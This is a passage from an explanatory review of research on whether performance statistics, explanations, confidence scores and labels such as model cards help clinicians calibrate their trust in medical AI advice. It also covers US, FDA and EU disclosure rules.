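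For the first four patients, participants had the Modified Centor score, a familiar rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from age, fever, cough, swollen glands and pus on the tonsils. For the other four, they had an AI's verdict of "positive" or "negative" and one of three randomly assigned kinds of supporting information. One group of 39 saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values next to those of the rapid strep test. Another 39 saw how much four features, such as redness and pus, had contributed to the verdict. The remaining 43 saw two similar throats with the same verdict and two throats with the opposite one. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers chose its verdicts and performance figures.

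| | Centor score | AI with performance statistics | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of participants' diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity of participants' diagnoses | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
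| Share of patients without strep throat sent for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Participants who saw the statistics agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score, but they trusted the AI less, felt they understood it less and ordered more tests for patients who did not have strep throat. All four differences were statistically significant. The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another in trust, understanding or testing. Participants who saw similar cases agreed with the AI more often than those who saw feature contributions, but neither group's agreement differed significantly from that of the group that saw statistics.

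Gomez and colleagues attribute the lower trust to clinicians' familiarity with the Centor score, which organisations such as the American College of Physicians endorse. Performance figures do not show how an AI reaches its verdict, so a low rating for understanding does not necessarily mean that participants misread the figures.

The experiment cannot show whether any of this information improved trust calibration, because the AI was right about every patient. Each participant judged two patients with strep throat and two without, so agreement with the AI was the average of participants' sensitivity and specificity. For the group given statistics, this was (0.62 + 0.77) / 2, or about 0.69. Anything that made people follow the AI more would have counted as an improvement, even if they would have followed wrong advice just as readily.

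The extra tests are also hard to interpret. The researchers treat them as an indirect sign of distrust, but participants did not know that the AI was always right. If its stated sensitivity and predictive values were below 100 per cent, a participant who believed those figures had a reason to order a test. Laboratory testing is, besides, the standard way to distinguish strep throat from a viral infection.

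Comparisons with the Centor score have further problems. Participants always used the score before the AI, so practice may have affected their results with the AI. They also saw a different set of patients with each. With the Centor score, they diagnosed strep throat in 10 per cent of the patients who had it and 25 per cent of those who did not, which is worse than chance. The researchers had included some misleading cases, and these may have been more of a problem in the first set.

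The score also gave a probability of strep throat instead of a diagnosis. The probability was 11 to 17 per cent for patients who had it and 5 to 10 per cent for those who did not. For patients who had it, the researchers counted a positive diagnosis as agreement with the score, but a doctor who reads "15 per cent" can reasonably conclude that the patient probably does not have it.

Nobody saw the AI's verdict without supporting information, so the study does not show what the statistics added. Jackson and colleagues count this experiment among five in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, but the improvement was relative to the Centor score. No group received a descriptive summary.

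### Neurosurgeons before and after seeing performance figures

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada how much they trusted an AI immediately before and after seeing its performance figures. Participants viewed brain scans from 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most severe grade, from grades II and III. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They next saw a colour map of the areas that had influenced the AI and could change their answer again.

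Twenty-nine participants completed the ratings, on scales from 0 to 10. On the trust scale, 5 meant neither trust nor distrust.

| | Before any information | After performance figures | After 25 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 5.31 | 6.72 | 6.62 |
| Willingness to use its suggestions in practice | 4.10 | 5.07 | 4.59 |

Both ratings rose significantly after participants saw the figures. The AI was right on 90.5 per cent of the test set that the figures came from and on 22 of the 25 scans in the study (88 per cent), so its stated and observed accuracy were close. But all participants saw the figures, so some of the rise may have come from the description of the AI that accompanied them, or simply from answering the question again.

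Average trust fell only slightly while participants worked through the scans, but their ratings spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 1.67 to 2.68. The median rose from 7 to 8 even though the average fell, so some participants must have lost a good deal of trust.

Participants' decisions better indicate whether they trusted the AI as much as it deserved. Their first answers differed from the AI's in 144 of 759 decisions.

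| Who was right | Disagreements | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 94 | 36 (38%) | 58 (62%) |
| The participant | 50 | 8 (16%) | 42 (84%) |

Participants switched more often when the AI was right, so they had some ability to recognise good advice. They still rejected most of the good advice, even after reading that the AI was highly accurate. They ended up with the right answer in 78 of the 144 disagreements, and would have been right in 94 if they had always switched. They mostly resisted wrong advice, but it came from only three scans, so this may reflect how obvious those errors were.

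Average accuracy was 82.5 per cent without help and 87.7 per cent with the AI's answers, about the same as for the AI alone. The colour maps made no significant difference. Jin and colleagues think this was because the maps gave no reasons or clinical descriptions that could have helped doctors spot a wrong prediction. Some participants wanted information beyond the performance figures, such as the AI's confidence in a prediction and the data the developers had used.

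We cannot tell what the figures did to these decisions. Participants might have rejected even more good advice without them, or the same amount.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

Professionals do not always resist wrong advice as well as these neurosurgeons did. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they thought came from different AI programs, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong.

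Before each session with AI, the researchers told the radiologists that the program's AUC was above 0.85. This was true, since the invented results had an AUC of 0.87. The researchers also varied whether radiologists thought the AI's result would stay on record, and whether a box marked the suspicious area. They analysed only five of the six radiologists' answers because the sixth had guessed that the experiment might be about the radiologists' own behaviour.

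| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly reported "normal" (4 films) | False alarms when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" (8 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each figure in the middle column comes from five people reading four films, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase in missed cancers was significant in all three sessions with AI. When the AI was right, radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

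Accurate information about the AI's overall performance was therefore not enough to protect the radiologists from its errors. Half of the patients had cancer, so the AI was wrong about 4 of the 41 films it called normal and 8 of the 49 it called abnormal. The AUC did not include these error rates, and even with them the radiologists would not have known which results to doubt.

Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists are more easily misled by an AI they believe to be accurate. If so, a high accuracy figure could increase the harm from the AI's remaining errors. Their experiment did not test this, because the radiologists heard the same statement before every session with AI.

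Keeping a record of the AI's result may have affected radiologists for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy. They raised more false alarms when they thought the result would stay in the patient's file (86.0 per cent) than when they thought it would be deleted (80.5 per cent). The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when a disagreement would be on record. If they are right, even a radiologist with perfectly calibrated trust may follow advice she believes is wrong.

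In the review by Jackson and colleagues, wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured this effect. Clinicians showed some resistance. In two studies they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and in others wrong advice lowered their trust or their confidence in their decisions. However, Jackson and colleagues conclude that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations were wrong.

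Explanations do not consistently solve this. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after they saw its explanation for a wrong answer, perhaps because the explanation was visibly poor.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* seems more encouraging. It tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 (88 per cent). Most of the AI's errors in these instances were missed fractures.

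This is good evidence that radiologists can correctly overrule an AI when most of them agree that it is wrong. But a majority is usually more reliable than one reader, and a radiologist working alone does not know what six colleagues would say. The count also leaves out any errors that the AI led most of the radiologists to accept.

### Confidence in individual results

Clinicians might recognise more errors if an AI showed its confidence in each result. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested this with 28 American professionals, about 60 per cent of them radiologists. Participants classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant, in five rounds of ten images. They had no AI in the first round. The second round provided the AI's classification, and the third added its probability for each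 class. The last two rounds added the location of the suspected tumour and the areas where the AI was more or less certain. The AI's overall accuracy was 81 per cent.

The researchers split the images by whether the AI was at least 90 per cent confident and compared each group with the round that showed no probabilities. Low confidence lowered trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced agreement, and participants took longer to decide. High confidence raised trust by 0.10 points, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.169). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

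The abstract also states that high confidence led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, based on a fall of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020). The same analysis reports a much larger but non-significant fall of 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). Both results could be correct only if the standard error of the second estimate were about 32 times that of the first. That is hard to believe when both come from the same people, so at least one of the numbers may be a misprint.

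Even the fall in trust is hard to interpret, because all participants completed the rounds in the same order. The round without probabilities came before the rounds with them, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. The paper also does not compare the AI's accuracy on high-confidence and low-confidence images. If the AI was equally accurate on both, participants had no good reason to trust it less when its confidence was low.

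Rezaeian and colleagues report that different levels of explanation, including confidence scores, did not improve trust in an earlier study of theirs. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which also tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer detection, warns that explanations can have adverse effects.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians first worked with the AI's diagnoses alone and later also had explanations and confidence information. The explanations raised their trust in the AI's decisions, but they did not respond to the confidence information, trusting uncertain predictions about as much as certain ones. Their trust depended significantly on whether they agreed with the diagnosis.

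A clinician who trusts the AI mainly when it agrees with her has little reason to change her mind when they disagree. This may be why the confidence information had no effect, although the study did not test this.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies on this topic. In one, information about the AI's certainty improved the interpretation of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but performance fell when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but less expert clinicians did not.

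Rezaeian and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who received continually updated information about a decision aid's confidence were less likely to follow its recommendations blindly.

### Research literature as a way to check advice

Clinicians can also check a recommendation against medical research instead of estimating how often the AI is right. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (Yang et al., 2023) presents a tool for this. The researchers based its design on how clinicians check one another's suggestions, because earlier attempts to explain an AI's workings or performance had not started from clinical practice.

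According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague*, researchers interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians. When doctors disagree about a treatment, they look for relevant studies and consider each one's quality and how well it fits the patient. Many also wanted to know whether the AI tool had been validated in clinical trials, which such tools usually have not. Yang said that "a doctor's primary job is not to learn how AI works".

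The prototype displayed the patient's details, the AI's suggestion and short summaries of relevant studies. GPT-3, an early large language model, found the studies and wrote the summaries. Yang explains in Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023) that the team built versions of the prototype for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. The doctors the team interviewed found the evidence easy to understand and preferred it to an explanation of the AI's inner workings.

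This information differs from both accuracy statistics and descriptive summaries. A trial may show that a drug helps patients like the doctor's, which gives her a reason to accept the AI's suggestion even if she knows nothing about the AI's record. She may also notice that the trial excluded patients with kidney disease, which her patient has.

The doctors' preferences do not show that the literature improved their calibration. A tool that searches for studies that support its own suggestion could make a wrong suggestion look well founded, and a language model may summarise a study incorrectly.

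Clinicians making treatment decisions also have options besides following or overruling the AI. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians who used the AI Clinician, a system that predicts the effects of treatment strategies. Those who found it most useful treated its output as additional evidence to combine with their own assessment. When a decision involves a quantity, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. If a doctor plans a dose of 10 units, the AI recommends 20 and she settles on 14, she has moved 40 per cent of the way. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, only two of which used such a measure.

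### Whether experience replaces performance information

Experienced clinicians might seem to need less information about an AI because they can judge its answers themselves. Jackson and colleagues found more studies of expertise than of any other factor. Definitions of expertise varied but were usually based on training or years of experience.

| What the studies measured | Lower among experts | No clear difference or relationship | Higher among experts |
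|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or its perceived helpfulness | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| How often clinicians followed the AI | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Improvement in performance with the AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Experts therefore tend to trust AI less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow wrong advice. The review suggests that this lower trust is roughly appropriate for experts as a group, because people who already perform well have less to gain from advice. But an expert who follows little advice may also reject advice that would have corrected her errors.

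An expert may need performance information even if she is better than the system on average. Suppose she is right on 90 per cent of scans of each type and uses the system from the earlier example, which was right on 95 per cent of ordinary scans and 40 per cent of scans with artefacts. If she knows only the system's overall accuracy of 84 per cent, she will ignore the system and get 90 of the 100 scans right. If she knows its accuracy on each type, she can rely on it for ordinary scans only and get 94 right.

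It is less certain whether experts would use such information. In one study, experts rated explanations as lower in quality than non-experts did. In two studies, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person. These results suggest that some clinicians discount any information from an AI, but do not show that experts discount accuracy figures or descriptions of failures in particular.

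The individual experiments add little. Among the neurosurgeons, junior doctors improved more with the AI than senior ones. In the strep throat study, participants with 11 to 15 years of experience detected more cases than those with one to three years, but the researchers did not report whether experience changed how people responded to the performance statistics. Rezaeian and colleagues found that older participants considered AI more useful, contrary to the general pattern in the review, but their study had only 28 participants.

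Jackson and colleagues describe a study of antidepressant selection in which clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated its advice as more useful but made worse decisions. In a 2025 study of mental health professionals using an AI for suicide prevention, teaching them about AI did not change their trust in it.

In comprehension tests, experienced doctors often misinterpret sensitivity and predictive values, so an expert who is good at judging X-rays may still misinterpret an AI's performance figures. None of these experiments compared clinicians by statistical training to see who benefited from such figures.

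### The missing comparison of words and numbers

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned professionals to read either a descriptive summary or statistics with the same content. Jackson and colleagues mention no such comparison among their 45 studies. One may still exist, since their search ended in May 2025 and they excluded 222 studies with fewer than 30 participants. That minimum would have ruled out the studies by Bernstein and Rezaeian, as well as Google's trial with 20 pathologists.

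The two studies in the review that come closest to this question compared explanations of individual results with general information about an AI. The explanations improved performance in one study and increased agreement with the AI in the other. These findings are a reason to expect that information about the case at hand will be more useful than an overall figure, but neither study tested descriptions of particular types of case or compared words with numbers.

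Adam and colleagues (2022) did vary the wording, in an experiment on decisions about whether to call emergency services, with advice from a biased AI. People followed the advice more often when it was worded as an instruction than when it presented the information neutrally. This matters for developers who write usage advice, because a direct instruction may be persuasive even when the system behind it is wrong. But the experiment varied the wording of the AI's advice in each case, not the description of its performance.

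## Model cards and product labels

Outside experiments, clinicians mostly depend on the developer or their own hospital to tell them how well an AI system performs. Researchers have proposed two standard documents for this: the model card, which can describe any kind of AI model, and the "Model Facts" label, which is written for clinicians. Both combine accuracy statistics with written descriptions.

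### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) suggests that developers publish a short document with every trained model so that potential users can compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The card's nine sections cover the model itself, its intended use, factors that may affect it, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical questions, and caveats and recommendations.

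The "factors" are groups of people or conditions, such as the lighting in a photograph, that may affect how well the model performs. The quantitative analyses give separate results for each. A complete card for the invented X-ray system would therefore include its sensitivity for standing patients and for patients lying down. Usage advice can go in the sections on intended use and caveats.

One of the paper's two example cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs, with charts of its error rates by age and gender. The paper explains in words that many of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling. Someone with only the charts would have to work this out, and would need to know that a "false discovery rate" is the share of flagged cases that are wrong.

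Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to serve developers, policymakers and users. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that the cards suit AI practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output. Doctors who use an AI's advice may also find the cards hard to understand, since Google's pathologists needed someone to translate metrics like those on the cards.

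### The Model Facts label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-page label for clinicians, laid out like the product information for food and drugs. The idea came from a discussion at Duke University's hospitals about a model that predicted which newly admitted patients would die during their stay. The developers meant the model to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. Someone asked whether doctors could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care.

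The team saw the danger when it recalled an earlier model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did survive more often, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed less treatment could have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

An accuracy statistic would not have revealed this problem, because the predictions could be perfectly accurate for patients who received the usual care. In the fact sheet for its own model, reproduced in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the Duke team therefore instructs clinicians not to use the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's treatment.

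Sendak and colleagues illustrate the Model Facts label with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its contents fall into these categories:

| Part of the label | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| Model name, hospital and version | Identification |
| Summary, and how the model calculates its risk score | Purpose and process |
| Validation and performance, including AUC and positive predictive value | Accuracy statistics |
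| Uses and directions, including which patients the model is for | Usage advice |
| Warning to use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it | Usage advice |
| Warning not to use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis | Usage advice |
| Warning not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation | Usage advice |
| Warning against assigning treatment automatically | Usage advice |

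None of the four warnings describes how the model behaves. A doctor who reads "Do not use in intensive care without further evaluation" learns that the model's performance there is uncertain. The warnings don't show a doctor on an ordinary ward which of her patients the model tends to misjudge, even if she follows all four. They help her decide whether to use the model, but are little help when she disagrees with it about a patient.

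The statistics on the label have a similar limitation. Sendak and colleagues write that the AUC gives a clinician who receives an alert "no actionable guidance", yet they include it. The positive predictive value is more useful, but it is an average over all the patients who trigger an alert. Researchers who study risk communication advise against using words alone, so Sendak and colleagues had a reason to keep some numbers.

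They present the label as a proposal that needs rigorous testing. They point to "Drug Facts" boxes, short tables of a medicine's benefits and harms, as an instructive example of communicating risk in health care. Other researchers had already evaluated these boxes in several randomised trials.

### The American certification rule

American law briefly required something similar for many predictive tools in patient records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies this software, and 99 per cent of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024. In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that gave developers until the end of that year to provide "source attributes", or background information about the decision support tools they supply.

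HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these attributes, including the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data. The rule required a plain-language description that users could read. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide, also covers quantitative measures of how valid and fair a predictive tool's output is, so the rule called for statistics as well as descriptions.

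In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, it proposed abolishing the requirement. Its reasons included a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and the fact that the rule covered certified software but not similar AI sold by many other companies (ONC, 2025).

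ONC also argued that the information had been useless. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute since the first systems came into use at the beginning of 2025, and it had found no evidence that the rule had led hospitals to remove poor algorithms or test them on local patients. When ONC adopted the rule, it had estimated that better choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

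This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the hospitals and software companies likely to know who opened a particular screen may have had no reason to publish it. ONC claimed that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes, citing a letter from the developers' trade association. The association wrote the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the first systems came into use, and its members stood to save money if the requirement were removed. Still, ONC had predicted large benefits, and after almost a year it could find no published evidence of them.

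ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it removes all the source attribute requirements, effective 28 December 2026. It also ends developers' duty under the certification programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

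Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that they would now have to vet AI tools without standard information. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Meanwhile, a hospital can ask for the same information in its contract with the developer. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may also have duties under nondiscrimination laws and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements.

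### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

The FDA regulates only some medical AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*), but software that analyses X-rays is usually a medical device under American law. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what manufacturers should tell users about such devices. It includes an example model card and an example public device summary that contains a model card.

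These would remain recommendations even in final form, and the draft's pages are marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources.

Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* interprets the change as a move towards giving clinicians the most relevant information instead of overloading them with detail. Developers may also have more freedom over how much they disclose about their algorithms. This could lead to shorter, more useful descriptions, or to ones that omit unfavourable information.

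Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply "instructions for use" that are concise, complete, correct and clear. This duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, a category that included medical devices in the original Act.

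All three sets of rules ask for a mixture of numbers and words:

| | Statistics | Descriptions of limits | Usage advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule (ends 28 December 2026) | Measures of validity and fairness | Known limitations and risks | Intended use, and uses to avoid |
| FDA draft guidance (not binding) | Performance measures, including results for subgroups | Known limitations | Intended use and instructions |
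| Article 13 of the EU's AI Act (not yet in application) | Accuracy, and where appropriate performance for particular groups | Circumstances that may affect accuracy or create risks | How to interpret the output and oversee the system |

A developer could meet such requirements with an overall accuracy figure and a general remark about poor-quality images. A radiologist would learn more from one sentence that combined the two, such as "The system finds 65 of every 100 collapsed lungs in patients lying down". Article 13 comes close to requiring this, since it mentions circumstances that affect accuracy, but it does not require a figure for each one.

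Article 13 is also addressed to "deployers", the organisations or people who use an AI system under their own authority. For a radiologist's AI tool, the deployer would normally be the hospital. The provider may fulfil its duty by sending the instructions to the purchasing department, and whether the radiologist sees them then depends on the hospital.

### What developers write in model cards

Developers often leave out the parts of a model card that would help users most. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between public model cards and what Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The researchers built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in missing sections while they develop a model, and a laboratory study suggested that it improved the documentation. The participants wrote cards, so the study does not show what readers would gain from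 better ones.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The limitations and evaluation sections, where a user would look for behaviour descriptions and accuracy statistics, were among those they most often left empty.

The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and downloads rose moderately. This suggests that documentation influences which models people choose. It doesn't show whether cards improve trust calibration, because people might download a model more often after reading either an honest card or a flattering one. If cards attract users, developers have a reason to write them and to make their models look good in them.

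Most models on Hugging Face are not clinical products, and many come from researchers or hobbyists who have no legal duty to describe them. Companies that supply hospitals may document their models more fully, but neither audit gives reason to expect developers to describe failures unless they are required to or customers press them to.

### Whether labels change reliance

ONC's argument was only about whether anyone opened the information. A clinician who opens a label may misunderstand it, or may understand it and still follow the system as before. In the experiment on reading comprehension with an AI, people who had correctly described where the AI failed often still left those questions to it.

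The evidence on labels for clinicians mostly concerns what they say they want. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews from 2026 in which clinicians and AI experts said that information about a system should be available at all times, preferably inside the software. They thought clinicians might otherwise ignore even essential facts. They also recommended presentations, e-learning and practice sessions. One clinician thought people would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day.

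Some of these participants preferred statistical language. AI experts and clinicians both described a language barrier between them, and participants suggested using terms clinicians know from their training, such as "P values" and "false positives". Familiar terms probably make a document easier to approach, but the comprehension tests show that doctors can recognise a term and still draw the wrong conclusion from the figure. Someone who asks for statistics may therefore need a predictive value or a count of false alarms rather than a sensitivity.

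The Duke team revised the fact sheet for its mortality model several times after comments from colleagues. Revising in response to comments is a sensible way to fix confusing wording, and conversations with users had shown the team that the sheet needed a warning about intensive care. But the comments do not show whether readers of the sheet made better decisions.

The instruction about intensive care could be valuable even if it has no effect on how well clinicians judge individual predictions. It is meant to stop a hospital from using the model for the wrong purpose, and it may do that even if only one manager reads it. A researcher who measured only how often doctors followed right and wrong predictions would miss this benefit.

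### Different hospitals and new versions

A developer's description of a model may be wrong for the hospital where a clinician uses it, because patients, equipment and the prevalence of disease differ between hospitals. Sendak and colleagues therefore want each hospital to have its own label, with results from its own patients, and to write a new one whenever it adopts a model from elsewhere. They compare this to how doctors choose antibiotics, which is partly from data on which drugs work against local bacteria.

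Local testing is the best way to address the problem, but it may require many patients. At the clinic where 5 per cent of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients include only 50 true cases. If the system flags 45 of these, its sensitivity in the sample is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent. The clinic would also need a reliable diagnosis for all 1,000 patients.

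Testing a behaviour description is even harder, because only a few of those 50 patients would be of the type it covers. Small hospitals may have to combine their results, or accept the developer's description untested and check only the overall figures.

A label can also go out of date in the hospital it was written for. The Model Facts label gives the model's name and version so that a clinician can check that it describes the software she is using, and Sendak and colleagues want every user to have access to a record of changes. But some changes do not involve a new model. When the Singapore clinic lowered its X-ray system's threshold, the system flagged more films. Its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values would all have changed. The AUC covers every threshold, so it would have stayed the same, and a label that reported only the AUC would not have reflected the change.

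According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's innovation institute supplements its labels by monitoring its models after installation, and it collected comments on its sepsis system through interviews, group discussions and the software itself. Clinicians can report new kinds of error this way, which can then be added to the label. They are unlikely to report errors they don't recognise, so the institute would still need to compare predictions with patients' eventual diagnoses to find those.

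### Descriptions by the seller

A company that sells an AI system knows the most about it, but also has an interest in making it sound good. It can do so without writing anything false, by describing weaknesses vaguely. For example, "Accuracy may be reduced on scans with artefacts" is true whether the system does slightly worse on those scans or gets most of them wrong.

The choice of test data can be just as misleading. Sendak and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate models on whatever data is easy to obtain, rather than on data that reflects the patients for whom hospitals will use them. A seller can therefore report an excellent figure that is calculated correctly but may not reflect how the model will perform on those patients. Sendak and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating good statistics as proof that a model improves care.

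Numbers make it harder for sellers to be vague, as long as the numbers and the words describe the same cases. Buyers can also ask how many test cases support each statement. Neither reveals failures the seller never tested for, so hospitals also need to test the AI themselves on important groups of patients.

Sendak and colleagues suggest that a hospital committee approve each model and its label, as similar committees already do for medicines. Duke created a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses to monitor whether its sepsis system was effective, and invited users to help design the evaluation. Such oversight is useful even when a hospital develops its own model, as Duke did, because a hospital may be as attached to its own invention as a company is to its product.

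HTI-1 let users modify source attributes as well as read them, so a hospital could replace a seller's general statement with its own results. After 28 December 2026, software developers no longer have to support this to keep their certification, though some may continue to.

### Getting the information to the radiologist

Under HTI-1, a developer could display source attributes directly, put them behind further screens or link to them from elsewhere. A link takes little effort to add and keeps the clinician's screen uncluttered, but she will click on it only if she already suspects that she needs the information. Radiologists who have never thought that a patient's position might matter are therefore unlikely to see a warning about patients lying down, although they need it most.

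This may partly explain why ONC found no sign that anyone used the information. If so, where developers put the information may have been a bigger problem than what it contained. The experiment with probability words supports this idea, since definitions in brackets helped readers but the same definitions behind a link made little difference.

Sendak and colleagues leave open whether a label belongs in the patient record, in a separate application or in an online register. They also raise the case of a clinician who receives a text message without realising that an AI model triggered it. She would have no reason to look for a label unless the message mentioned the model.

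The best-supported reply is to show each piece of information when it applies, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their descriptions and as Cai and colleagues suggest for the prostate assistant. For example, X-ray software could detect that a patient was lying down and print the system's sensitivity for such patients next to its answer.

Software can show reminders only for types of case it can recognise, and clinicians may stop reading them if they appear too often. A sensible compromise is to keep the full label for the people who choose and monitor the system, and to show the radiologist the few facts that could change her decision about the image she is reading. Someone at the hospital has to choose those facts and revise them with every software update.
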